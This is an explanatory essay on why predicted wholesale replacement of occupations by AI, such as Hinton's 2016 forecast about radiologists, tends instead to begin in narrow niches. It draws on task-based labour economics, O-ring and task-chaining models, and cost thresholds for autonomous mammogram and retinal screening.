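# Why predicted wholesale technological replacement usually arrives in narrow niches

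## The forecast of wholesale replacement and how to test it

A forecast of wholesale replacement is a prediction that machines will soon do nearly all of an occupation's tasks and that employment in it will collapse. Forecasters have made such predictions about translators, securities traders and several kinds of doctor. A common reply is that machines do come into use, but first for one narrow part of the work. The best-known recent forecast concerns radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now".

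Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme at the university's Rotman School of Management, held the conference on 27 October 2016. A radiology resident writing in The New Republic in 2024 quoted more of the remark than most retellings do. Hinton said it was "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples, would do better than radiologists. He then conceded that it might take ten years, and added that there were already plenty of radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was present, recalls that the two other AI pioneers on stage, Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, did not object. Sutton nods along in the video, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Both of Hinton's deadlines have now passed, and radiologists are still in demand, as O'Donnell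 and Jones observed in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* in November 2026.

### A prediction and a prescription

Gans argues that Hinton's remark contains two claims that should be judged separately. Hinton predicted that AI would take over a task, making diagnoses from medical images with no human involved, and he recommended that people no longer be trained for the occupation. He was an expert on what neural networks could learn to do, but whether to close a training programme also depends on many other things.

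The prescription follows from the prediction only if several other premises hold. Reading images would have to be nearly all that radiologists do, but Lohr (2025) points out in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that they also advise surgeons, talk to patients and work through medical records. Hospitals would have to order about as many scans as before, even once each scan became cheaper to read. Regulators and insurers would have to accept readings that no doctor had checked. Gans notes that insurers have been reluctant to do so because a faulty program can repeat its mistake across many patients.

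After college, an American radiologist trains for ten or eleven years: four in medical school, one in general medicine, four in a radiology residency and one or two in a fellowship. A student who entered medical school in 2016 would therefore have finished in 2026 or later, so it made some sense to act on a ten-year forecast at once. But the same delay made the advice harmful if the forecast was wrong. If hospitals had closed their residencies in 2016 and changed their minds in 2021, they would have waited at least five more years for the next new radiologist. Nobody closed the residencies, though the resident in The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like Hinton's. By September 2026, the question under discussion was how to train radiologists who work with AI, the subject of *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026).

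The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016) doubted the prescription early on. In December 2016, their *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* argued that AI lowers the cost of prediction, but that decisions also require human judgment. Their later book *Prediction Machines* examined Hinton's statement and listed five roles that would remain for people, at least in the short and medium term: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technologies, and overriding the machine when a person has information it lacks. The book said radiologists might not keep those roles, since other specialists could take them over or a new job could combine radiology with pathology.

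The prediction in the 2016 remark has held up better than the advice. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, one commercial program working alone read mammograms better than 61% of 101 radiologists across nine sets of test cases. That result covers one task under test conditions, which is much narrower than reading whatever scans arrive at a hospital in a day. Still, the remark was less wrong about the technology than about what a radiologist's job consists of.

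Hinton has gradually come to much the same view. In 2023 he gave deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, which moved the date to between 2033 and 2038. In a 2025 email to Lohr, he said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In an undated talk summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he said he had been off by about a factor of three. Tripling the original five years gives a date of about 2031.

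Hinton went further in a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He said that demand for health care is elastic, so doctors order more scans when reading each one costs less. He also said he had based his picture of radiologists on a former student who had a medical degree, did not particularly like people, and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

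"Direction" is ambiguous here. In 2025 Hinton expected that a combination of AI and a radiologist would soon interpret most images. In 2026 he expected that AI would eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on perhaps a few very tricky ones. These forecasts differ in whether a radiologist is involved in every case or in hardly any, and distinguishing them requires more exact terms.

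### The terms, applied to one mammogram

A task is one identifiable piece of work with an input and an output. For example, in reading a screening mammogram, the input is a set of X-ray images of the breasts of a woman without symptoms, and the output is either a report that the images look normal or a recall for further tests. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer hires one worker to do. The radiologist who reads the mammogram also reads other kinds of scan and talks with other doctors as part of the same job.

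Substitution happens when software reads a mammogram instead of the radiologist who would have read it before. Wholesale replacement requires that machines do nearly all the tasks of an occupation and that employment in it collapses. If software read every mammogram at a clinic that still employed as many radiologists as before, there would be a great deal of substitution but no replacement.

An assistive system is software whose output a person must review before it takes effect. It might circle a suspicious spot on a mammogram, or also grade how suspicious the spot looks. Vara, a Berlin company that makes screening software, treats marking and grading as separate generations of product. In its medical service codes, the American Medical Association similarly distinguishes "assistive" software, which detects, from "augmentative" software, which analyses or measures. These distinctions matter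 little for replacement, because a radiologist still has to interpret the mammogram in either case.

An autonomous system is software whose output takes effect without a person reviewing the individual case. For example, a program might report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist looking at the images. The system is still autonomous if people monitor its overall record, for instance by tracking how many cancers a clinic finds each month.

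Software can assess some mammograms autonomously if it can abstain on the others and pass them to a person. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed such a design in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. The program estimates the certainty of each assessment, acts automatically on those above a threshold set by the developer, and refers the rest to a radiologist. A higher threshold sends more mammograms to the radiologist and, if the certainty estimates are any good, leaves fewer errors among those the program decides alone.

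A niche is a set of cases, limited by input, user, place or stakes, in which a machine does the task without a person repeating it. For mammograms, the input might be limited to images that the software rates as clearly normal, and the place to an organised screening programme. The European certification that Vara won in September 2026 has these limits, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

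For any reader of mammograms, human or machine, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose images the reader flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whose images the reader passes as normal. In one experiment that *ESR Essentials* reports, readers with AI support had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%, so they missed 14 of every 100 cancers and flagged 21 of every 100 women without cancer. Software that is only allowed to clear mammograms as normal sends all the others to a radiologist, so it can miss a cancer but cannot itself raise a false alarm.

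### What the claim is, and what would refute it

In testable form, the claim about narrow niches is that where forecasters predicted wholesale replacement, the first unsupervised use of the machines covers a small, describable subset of the occupation's cases. "Describable" means that someone could write down the subset's boundary in advance. "Small" refers to its share of the occupation's work. Its share of a single task is also worth knowing, because that can be large even when its share of the occupation's work is tiny. For example, about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, by Vara's figure, so a program that cleared all of the normal ones would do most of the reading in a screening programme, but it would not handle CT scans, consultations or women who come in with symptoms.

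Assistive software is not evidence for or against the claim, however common it becomes. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital system, uses more than 250 AI models. Lohr describes one that measures kidney volume at a click, which saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per examination, but the radiologist still draws the conclusions.

Every technology starts somewhere, and a determined defender of the niche claim could call any deployment, however large, a big niche. The claim therefore needs a test stated beforehand. The clearest refutation would be an occupation in which machines took over nearly all the tasks at once, without first working alone on a limited class of cases. Hinton has named a candidate. He told Big Technology that AI will replace all the people who answer calls in call centres, because demand for that service does not grow much when it gets cheaper. His interviewer replied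 that, according to companies that build such systems, the AI handles simple requests such as password resets and passes anything deeper to a person. If that account is right, AI in call centres has a niche and abstains outside it, much as it does with mammograms. Hinton's forecast cannot count against the claim until it comes true.

The claim could also be true but useless in practice, if technologies start in narrow niches but spread so fast that the narrow start makes no difference to anyone's plans. A reasonable measure of "fast" is the time it takes to train a worker. If software had gone from clearing easy mammograms in 2016 to doing nearly all of a radiologist's work by 2026, a student who entered medical school in 2016 would have qualified for a job that no longer existed, and Hinton's advice would have been good however narrow the first niche was.

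General-purpose software might cause a spread like that. In 2025 the radiologist Charles Kahn told Lohr that AI tools "for the most part look for one thing", and a tool that looks for one thing can hardly take over a radiologist's whole day. That limit may be easing. 快科技's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, announced that the journal *Science* had published a general-purpose medical imaging system from Alibaba. The claim, however, concerns what hospitals let a system decide alone, which is separate from what it can read. The claim would hold if hospitals kept that permission narrow even for systems with broad ability, but it would fail if they granted broad permission soon after the systems gained that ability.

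### The trouble with famous failures

Hinton's forecast is famous partly because it failed. It was also confident, gave a date, and came from a man who later won a Nobel Prize. Other forecasts from the same autumn have had far less attention. An opinion article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 2016 predicted that machine learning would "displace much of the work of radiologists", according to AuntMinnie's *Will machine learning turn radiologists into losers?* (2016). In November, a month after Hinton spoke, the radiologist Keith Dreyer told the profession's largest annual meeting that AI would augment radiologists rather than make them obsolete, according to RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016). Dreyer has been right so far, but hardly anyone quotes him. An early leader in The Economist, *AI, radiology and the future of work*, also holds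 up well. It advised readers to ask whether AI could replace people at a specific task instead of a job, and it expected cheaper imaging to raise demand.

Memorable failures are therefore a selected sample. They can show that forecasts of replacement sometimes fail, and suggest how, but they cannot show how often. Forecasts that came true may be missing from the sample because few people retell a prediction that now looks obvious. Estimating the failure rate would require collecting forecasts without regard to how they turned out.

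Radiology has one advantage over a case picked in hindsight because people singled it out in advance as the occupation most at risk. Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine. A dead canary might have died of something else, but a live one means that the air is fine, so radiologists' survival should make people more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. This inference works only if radiologists face the same conditions as other workers. Radiologists hold medical licences, their software needs regulatory approval, and insurers hesitate to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has made. AI could displace workers in an occupation without those protections even if radiologists keep their jobs. One occupation, even a well-chosen one, cannot settle whether AI will replace workers widely, and different kinds of evidence suit different parts of that question.

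Economic theory can explain why machines should take over some tasks before others, and case histories can show in what order and how fast they did. Regulatory records can show which cases a machine may decide alone. Clinical trials can show whether the machines work, usage data whether anyone uses them, and employment statistics whether jobs disappeared. A full record of past forecasts can show how often they came true, a rate that can't be worked out from the famous failures alone.

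## Why automating tasks seldom removes a job at once

### The task model

Economists usually analyse automation with a task model, in which production consists of many tasks and a firm assigns each one to workers or machines. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane introduced the approach in 2003 to explain how computers changed American jobs. They argued that computers replace people at routine tasks, which a programmer can reduce to explicit rules, and make people more productive at problem-solving and communication. Freund and Mann (2025) interpret the longer history similarly, arguing that automation changes what workers do within a job long before it eliminates the job.

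Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the model in papers published in 2018 and 2019. In their version, a firm gives a task to capital, meaning machines and software, when capital can do it more cheaply than labour. This has a displacement effect, because workers lose the task. It also has a productivity effect, because cheaper production lets the firm sell more and so hire more people for tasks machines still can't do. Innovation also creates new tasks for people. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites app developers, data scientists and drone pilots as examples.

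An industry's total wages equal its value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms) multiplied by labour's share of that value. For example, a hypothetical industry has value added of $100 million and pays $60 million of it in wages. Machines then take over some tasks, and labour's share falls to 50%. If lower costs raise value added to $120 million, wages stay at $60 million, but if value added rises only to $105 million, wages fall to $52.5 million. Economists call the second outcome "so-so automation", in which the machine is just good enough to replace the worker but not to make the industry much more productive.

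### The arithmetic of a radiologist's day

The effect of automating one task depends on how much of the working day that task fills. For *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist*, Dhanoa, Dhesi and colleagues (2013) had a trained observer follow 14 staff radiologists at three hospitals in the Vancouver area in October and November 2012. The radiologists spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images, 12.7% preparing and monitoring studies and 10.9% on image-guided procedures, according to Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day*. The remaining 40% went to other activities, and much of the work besides interpretation came as unplanned interruptions.

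If software did all the interpretation and nobody checked it, the other 64% of a radiologist's work would still take as long per patient. Each radiologist could therefore handle at most 1.56 times as many patients (1/0.64).

The effect on employment then depends on demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%. Each radiologist handles 1.56 times as many scans, so if the price of a scan is proportional to the cost of the radiologist's labour, the price falls to 64% of its old level. With an elasticity of e, doctors order 1.56ᵉ times as many scans, and the number of radiologists changes by a factor of 1.56ᵉ⁻¹. Employment falls to 0.80 times its old level if the elasticity is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises to 1.25 times if it is 1.5.

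Other estimates of reading time are higher. *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations* estimates that other tasks and switching between tasks take up to 50% of a radiologist's time, which leaves at least half for reading. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* averages the Vancouver results with those of a study of a neuroradiology fellow and gets 66.7%, but this figure includes performing studies as well as interpreting them. The table repeats the calculation for these figures and for a hypothetical radiologist who spends 90% of the day reading.

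| Share of time that software frees | Largest rise in output per radiologist | Employment at elasticity 0.5 | Employment at elasticity 1 | Employment at elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (Dhanoa and colleagues) | 1.56 times | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 50% (*Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations*) | 2 times | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 67% (*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*) | 3 times | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
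| 90% (invented) | 10 times | 0.32 | 1.00 | 3.16 |

The last row matters because many radiologists now work remotely and do little but read scans, much like the former student on whom Hinton based his forecast. The Vancouver study covered radiologists who worked on site in hospitals. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* argues that radiologists spend a minority of their time on diagnosis, but this does not protect the jobs of those who spend nearly all their time on it. If demand is inelastic, two-thirds of those jobs could disappear. The elastic case is also hard to believe in this row, since a tenfold fall in price would have to raise the number of scans about 32-fold.

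The assumption about price matters even more. The price of a scan also covers the scanner, a technologist and a building. Suppose the radiologist accounts for a fifth of the price, which is another invented figure. Removing 36% of that fifth makes the scan only about 7% cheaper. With an elasticity of 1, doctors then order about 8% more scans, and employment falls to 69% of its old level instead of staying the same. Keeping every radiologist in work would require an elasticity of about 6. Growth in imaging for other reasons, such as an ageing population, could still offset the lost jobs.

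The calculation also assumes that the software is free, wages stay constant and no new tasks appear. A saving of 36% of the day is an upper limit, since a radiologist who has to check the software's readings saves less.

iKang, a Chinese chain with more than 150 medical centres and clinics, employs radiologists mainly to look for abnormalities in scans from routine health examinations. A University of Hong Kong case study (HKU, 2026) reports that iKang still needed radiologists after adopting AI, but that AI changed which kind it needed. One company can't show what would happen across the occupation, but this case does show that a job consisting mostly of reading scans can survive the introduction of software that reads them.

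### When the quality of tasks multiplies

In many jobs, doing one task badly spoils the rest. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled this kind of production and named his model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the quality of the whole is the qualities of its steps multiplied together. If workers get each step of a ten-step process right 99% of the time, the whole comes out right about 90% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to about 60%.

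*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to a worker who divides fixed hours among several tasks and does each one better the more time she gives it. When a machine takes over one task, she can spend the freed hours on the others, which the paper calls the focus mechanism. If software sorts routine scans, for instance, a radiologist can give more attention to difficult diagnoses.

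Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out the algebra, and an invented job with four tasks illustrates it. Output is the product of the four tasks' qualities, and the quality of the worker's tasks rises in proportion to the time she spends on them. At first she gives each task a quarter of her time and does it at a quality of 1, so output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine takes over one task, she can give a third of her time to each of the other three, which raises their quality to 4/3. Output is then (4/3)³, or about 2.37, multiplied by the quality of the machine's work. The machine therefore raises output if its quality is above about 0.42, which is less than half the quality the worker achieved on that task.

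Handing over each further task requires a better machine. Giving it a second task raises output further only once its quality reaches 0.59, and giving it a third only once its quality reaches 1. By then the worker spends the whole day on the last task and does it at a quality of 4. Nothing gets produced without her until the machine exceeds that quality, at which point it can replace her and she adds nothing.

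The same case shows why firms may automate tasks in batches. Suppose the machine's quality is 1 and the firm pays a rent of 1.4 units of output for each task it automates. Automating one task raises output by 1.37, which is less than the rent. Automating two raises output by 3 and costs 2.8, so the firm will automate both. At a rent above 1.5 it would automate neither. A small fall in the rent can therefore take the firm from no automated tasks to two at once.

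These numbers hold only if quality rises in proportion to time. A radiologist who spent four times as long on a consultation would not give advice four times as good, so in practice a machine could take over the last task well before it reached a quality of 4. The general pattern holds as long as extra attention helps somewhat and the tasks depend on one another.

In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, Autor (2026) makes a similar argument about the whole economy, asking whether anyone would miss workers if everyone decided not to go to work. As long as some necessary tasks require people, the value of an extra hour of labour grows with total output. Once machines can do every task, an hour of labour is worth only the computing power it saves, however large the economy becomes.

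Gans and Goldfarb conclude that common indices of occupational exposure overstate the number of jobs at risk when tasks complement one another. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could in principle do or speed up, and the indices add those tasks together. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tested a related prediction with résumés and job postings from 2010 to 2023. They compared occupations within firms and measured how closely each firm's AI applications matched the tasks of each occupation. When average exposure was one standard deviation higher, the occupation's share of the firm's employment fell by about 14%. But for a given average, that share rose by about 8% when exposure was one standard deviation more uneven across tasks. This is consistent with workers shifting their effort to tasks that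 AI does not affect. The data end in 2023, however, so they provide little evidence about recent AI systems, which can do a much wider range of tasks.

### Jobs with few tasks

Under the O-ring argument, workers keep their jobs only while some task remains for them to do. Imas therefore expects firms to automate jobs with few tasks sooner. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If the job has 19 other tasks that still need a person, the firm spends the $10 million and still has to pay the worker's wage. If it is the only task left, the firm spends the same amount but can stop paying the wage.

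Imas compares long-haul truck drivers with management consultants. About 3 million Americans drive trucks for a living. On long routes the job is mostly driving, since other people handle the loading and logistics. A consultant does at least seven or eight tasks, including research, data analysis, presentations and talking to clients. Exposure indices rank the consultant as more exposed to AI, but Imas thinks the driver is in more danger, because a machine that reliably did one task, driving, could replace the whole job.

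A job with few tasks may disappear quickly once a machine can handle most cases, but automation may still begin in a niche. Driving is one task, but it includes motorways and city streets, clear weather and snow. A machine can start with some of those cases and leave the others to people. Imas notes that Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run autonomous trucks commercially, on constrained routes.

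Jobs with many tasks carry a different risk, that of sudden automation. A reader commenting on Imas's essay pointed out that firms might wait until others had worked out how to automate 19 of a consultant's 20 tasks, and then automate the job almost overnight. The consultant would become more valuable until then, so rising pay would not be evidence that the job was safe.

Firms can also change what a job contains. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where a radiologist classifies images and advises other doctors, while a technical specialist handles quality assurance and oversees the software. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could combine advising and oversight in one job, or assign advising to a senior clinician and oversight to a specialist. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) shows that a firm can keep a senior job through such a change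 while eliminating the less expert role that used to do the automated task. Employment among radiologists could then look healthy while their assistants lost work.

### Chains of steps

The models above leave out the order in which people do things. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a fixed sequence of steps, where a step is roughly what other economists call a task. A person can do a step, or AI can do it and a person can check the result. AI can also do several adjacent steps, which the paper calls an AI chain, with a person checking only the end product. The paper's example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. AI might do the three middle steps, and the data scientist would check only the draft.

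A chain of automated steps needs only one check per attempt, however long it is, but a longer chain is more likely to fail because every step has to succeed. The worker sends failed attempts back until one succeeds, so if a check takes t minutes and three steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expected checking time is t/(q₁q₂q₃) minutes.

Demirer and colleagues give a numerical example with three steps:

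| Step | Time by hand | Time to check AI's work | AI's chance of success | Cheapest way to do the step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | By hand: 25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | By hand: 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | AI with a check: 4.4 |

The three steps cost 35.4 in total when taken one at a time. If AI does all three and the worker checks only the last, the cost is 4/(0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), or 15.6. AI does the second step, even though it fails at it 70% of the time, because having a person do it would lose the savings on the first.

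The order of the steps matters for the same reason. In another of the paper's examples, two steps suit AI fairly well and two suit it badly. If they alternate, the firm's cheapest option is to use no AI, at a cost of 28. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, AI can do both with a single check, and the cost falls to 24.2. So two occupations with the same share of exposed tasks can differ in how much of their work AI does. AI may also improve for a while with little effect, then have a large effect once it is reliable enough to make a longer chain worthwhile.

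The model assumes that the person at the end can recognise a failure, and that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. These assumptions are reasonable for a computer program that either runs or crashes, but less so for a radiology report, since a doctor who reads only the text cannot see a tumour that the software missed. The model also assumes that a person checks the end of every chain. It can therefore explain how much work AI does between checks, but not when a firm or regulator will drop the last check and make the whole chain autonomous.

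To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined a US government database of occupations and their tasks, ratings of which tasks AI could speed up, and records of what people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude for. The database does not give the order of the tasks, so they had a language model put them in order. They also used 525 groups of business processes for which practitioners had recorded the order of the steps.

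The steps that AI did tended to be next to one another. Runs of consecutive AI steps averaged 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, both longer than in randomly shuffled versions of the same data. Across occupations, AI was also more likely to do a given kind of step when it did the neighbouring steps too. These findings are all correlations, and the evidence on scattered steps is weaker, since AI did less of the work where suitable steps were further apart in the business processes, but there was no clear relationship across occupations.

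An average of 1.45 also means that most runs had only one step. The usage data came from chatbot conversations, where a person usually reads each answer, so they may understate how long the chains are when companies build AI into their own systems. Still, the data are consistent with AI first taking over short stretches of work between human checks.

### Whether jobs divide into tasks at all

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that economists can describe jobs as sets of tasks. In a June 2025 comment quoted by Willison (2025), he noted that the number of radiologists was growing even though, as far as he could tell, "there is no identified 'task' at which human radiologists beat AI". He invited readers to try dividing their own jobs into well-defined tasks so that automating every task would automate the whole job. He suspected that most people would find this impossible, and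 that the task model seems plausible mainly for jobs we don't understand well.

His claim about radiologists goes too far. The mammography program that beat 61% of radiologists in tests did not beat the other 39%. Works in Progress reports that most tools can diagnose only abnormalities that are common in their training data, and often do worse in hospitals than in tests. When he wrote, radiologists were still better than software at reading rare findings on an unfamiliar hospital's scanners, which is a fairly well-defined task. But his broader point does not depend on this. Even if software read every image better than any radiologist, a list of tasks might leave out whatever makes those tasks a single job.

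One possible reason automating tasks seldom removes a job at once is that doing one task makes a person better at the next. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) presents an argument of this kind by the economist Philip Trammell. A programmer might spend half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI takes over the writing, but she needs twice as long to debug code she did not write, the AI saves her no time. Similarly, a radiologist who has not looked at a scan may find it harder to discuss it with the surgeon.

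Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) observe that employers pay for jobs, not separate tasks. They distinguish weak bundles of tasks, which a firm can split up cheaply, from strong ones, which it can't. In a weak bundle, AI takes over a task and the job narrows, which reduces employment if demand is inelastic enough. In a strong bundle, AI helps the person do the job, but the person stays involved in every part of it.

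This concedes much of Narayanan's point, since a job that is a strong enough bundle cannot usefully be divided into tasks. It also risks being circular if the only sign of a strong bundle is that AI has failed to break it. Economists need some way to tell in advance which bundles are strong, and direct evidence is scarce, as *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) acknowledges. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) suggests one criterion by defining bundled tasks as those that nobody can trade separately from the job. Remote radiology companies already sell image reading to hospitals on its own, so at least some of that work is not bundled by this definition. The bundle is probably stronger for a hospital radiologist who also performs biopsies and answers surgeons' questions about the scans she has just read.

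## Which tasks theory expects to be automated first

If a hospital can buy image reading separately from the rest of a radiologist's job, it can also buy it from a software company. Whether the software is worth buying depends on how many scans the hospital has, how much it saves per scan, and how much the software's mistakes cost.

### The threshold condition

Suppose first that a machine does a task either in every case or in none. Each case saves labour worth s and costs c to run. The machine may also make mistakes that the worker would not have made. If it makes p extra errors per case and each one costs L, errors cost pL per case on average. With N cases a year, automation pays when

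N × (s − c − pL) > F

where F is the yearly fixed cost of building the system, getting it approved and monitoring it. The operator, meaning whoever runs the machine, spreads one-off costs over the years it expects to use the system. A machine that is more accurate than the worker has a negative p, so its operator gains from avoided errors as well as from saved labour.

If the amount in brackets is negative, the operator loses money on every case, so more volume increases the loss. If it is positive, automation pays once volume is high enough.

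Now suppose the machine can abstain. The operator chooses the share of cases, a, that the machine keeps, and people do the rest. The software still has to examine every case to decide which ones to keep, so the running cost applies to all N cases, while the savings and the errors come only from the kept ones:

N × [a × (s − p(a) × L) − c] > F

The error rate is now p(a) because it rises as the machine keeps more of the harder cases.

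Machine translation and some medical tests offer real cases of abstention, but invented figures are easier to follow. A hypothetical screening clinic handles 100,000 scans a year. Software clears half of them without a radiologist, saving 10 euros of the radiologist's time on each. It misses one more cancer per 10,000 cleared scans than a radiologist would, and each extra miss costs 50,000 euros. The vendor charges 1 euro per scan to cover development and approval, and the clinic spends 100,000 euros a year on monitoring. The table shows the yearly result in euros for this clinic, for a smaller one, and for software that clears 80% of scans but makes three extra misses per 10,000 cleared.

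| Scans a year | Share cleared | Labour saved | Cost of extra misses | Software | Monitoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50% | 500,000 | 250,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 gain |
| 20,000 | 50% | 100,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 70,000 loss |
| 100,000 | 80% | 800,000 | 1,200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 loss |

A clinic that clears half its scans makes 1.50 euros per scan before monitoring costs, so it needs about 67,000 scans a year to break even. The smaller clinic loses money because it has too few scans to cover those costs.

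The clinic in the last row has enough scans but clears too many of them. Raising the share it clears from 50% to 80% adds 30,000 cleared scans and 19 extra misses, so each added scan saves 10 euros but costs nearly 32 in errors. The clinic should stop clearing scans once the next one's chance of an extra miss reaches 2 in 10,000, which is the 10-euro saving divided by the 50,000-euro cost of a miss. This cut-off does not depend on volume, so a bigger clinic has no more reason than a small one to clear risky scans. In this example, the profitable niche has to be narrow because misses are expensive and high-volume because monitoring is a fixed cost.

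The niche would be wider if errors cost less. If a miss cost 10,000 euros, the larger clinic would gain 360,000 euros by clearing 80% of its scans and only 250,000 by clearing half. The clinic's gains would be the same if a miss still cost 50,000 euros but the patient bore 40,000 of it. The clinic would then choose to clear 80%, although it and its patients together would lose 600,000 euros, which is a good reason not to let the clinic choose the niche.

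Higher volume also makes it easier to detect when the software gets worse. A clinic that clears 50,000 scans a year would expect five extra misses, or 15 if the software deteriorated to three extra misses per 10,000 scans. It would probably notice the difference, if it could count the misses at all. A clinic that clears 10,000 would expect only one, and would have three or more in about 8% of years by chance, even if the software had not deteriorated.

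### Choosing the cases a machine keeps

The calculation above assumes that the clinic knows how error rates vary from case to case. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) treats finding this out as a separate problem from making the diagnosis, one that researchers had neglected.

They divide the cases into a set S for the machine and a set T for people. For each case x, g(x) is the machine's expected error and f(x, k) is the expected human error after k units of effort, such as k doctors looking at the same image. The planner then chooses the two sets, and the effort kₓ for each case in T, to minimise

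Σ g(x) over the cases in S + Σ f(x, kₓ) over the cases in T

without using more human effort than is available. Full automation puts every case in S, and no automation puts every case in T. If people spend the same effort on each case they keep, a simple method is to rank the cases by f − g, the human error minus the machine's, and give the machine those at the top.

Raghu and colleagues tried this on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which high blood sugar damages the eye and can cause blindness. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5%, and an algorithm that handled every photograph had one of about 4%. Dividing the photographs between the algorithm and the doctors worked better than using either alone, with an error rate of about 3.5%.

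One reason is that its performance was uneven. It made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs and far more than its average on a few others. Giving it the easy photographs also let more doctors look at each hard one. This resembles the focus mechanism in Gans and Goldfarb's model, except that the freed effort goes to harder cases of the same task instead of to other tasks.

The paper also considers a planner who counts a machine's error as worse than a doctor's, by a factor λ. On the photographs where the algorithm makes no errors, the penalty is zero however large λ is, so the planner can still leave those cases to the machine. If this holds generally, people can distrust machines a great deal and still have good reason to let them work alone in a niche.

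However, making no errors on a set of test images does not prove that an algorithm's error rate is zero. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2 in 10,000, the cut-off in the clinic example, a developer would need about 15,000 consecutive error-free cases. The algorithm must also identify the easy cases before anyone knows the right answers. Raghu and colleagues first used a simple measure of uncertainty, m(1 − m), where m is the algorithm's estimate of the probability of disease. This is highest when m is 0.5 and close to zero when the algorithm is nearly certain either way. They got better results by training separate predictors of the algorithm's errors and the doctors' errors. A developer can therefore widen a niche by improving the choice of which cases to automate, even if the diagnoses get no better.

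### Which vision tasks were cheap enough

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated how many real tasks pass a threshold like this for computer vision, software that interprets images. They identified 414 vision tasks in American businesses outside farming, using O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. They asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker had to be, and estimated the cost of fine-tuning an existing vision model (training it further on examples of the task) to reach that accuracy.

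Because the machine has to match the worker, the extra errors in the threshold condition are assumed to be zero, and the cost of avoiding them is included in the cost of building the system. Svanberg and colleagues use the term "minimum viable scale" for the volume at which a machine becomes as cheap as a worker.

Svanberg and colleagues illustrate this with a small bakery. Its five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their work checking ingredients, so a camera that spotted spoiled food would save about $14,000 a year. They estimate that the engineering for a typical system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Spread over the five-year life they assume, at a 5% discount rate, that is about $630,000 a year. On these figures, a bakery would need about 220 bakers for the camera to pay for itself, even if data and computing were free.

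Running the system costs almost nothing by comparison. A processor that rented for 34 cents an hour could classify about 50 million images an hour. Nearly all the cost is therefore fixed, so whether automation pays off depends mainly on how many times the system is used.

About 36% of American jobs outside farming included at least one vision task, but only 8% included one that the employer could profitably automate. Firms could profitably automate 23% of vision work, measured by pay. This share rose only to 49% when Svanberg and colleagues assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team. Many tasks occupy so few people in any one firm that even a modest project costs more than it saves. A firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work.

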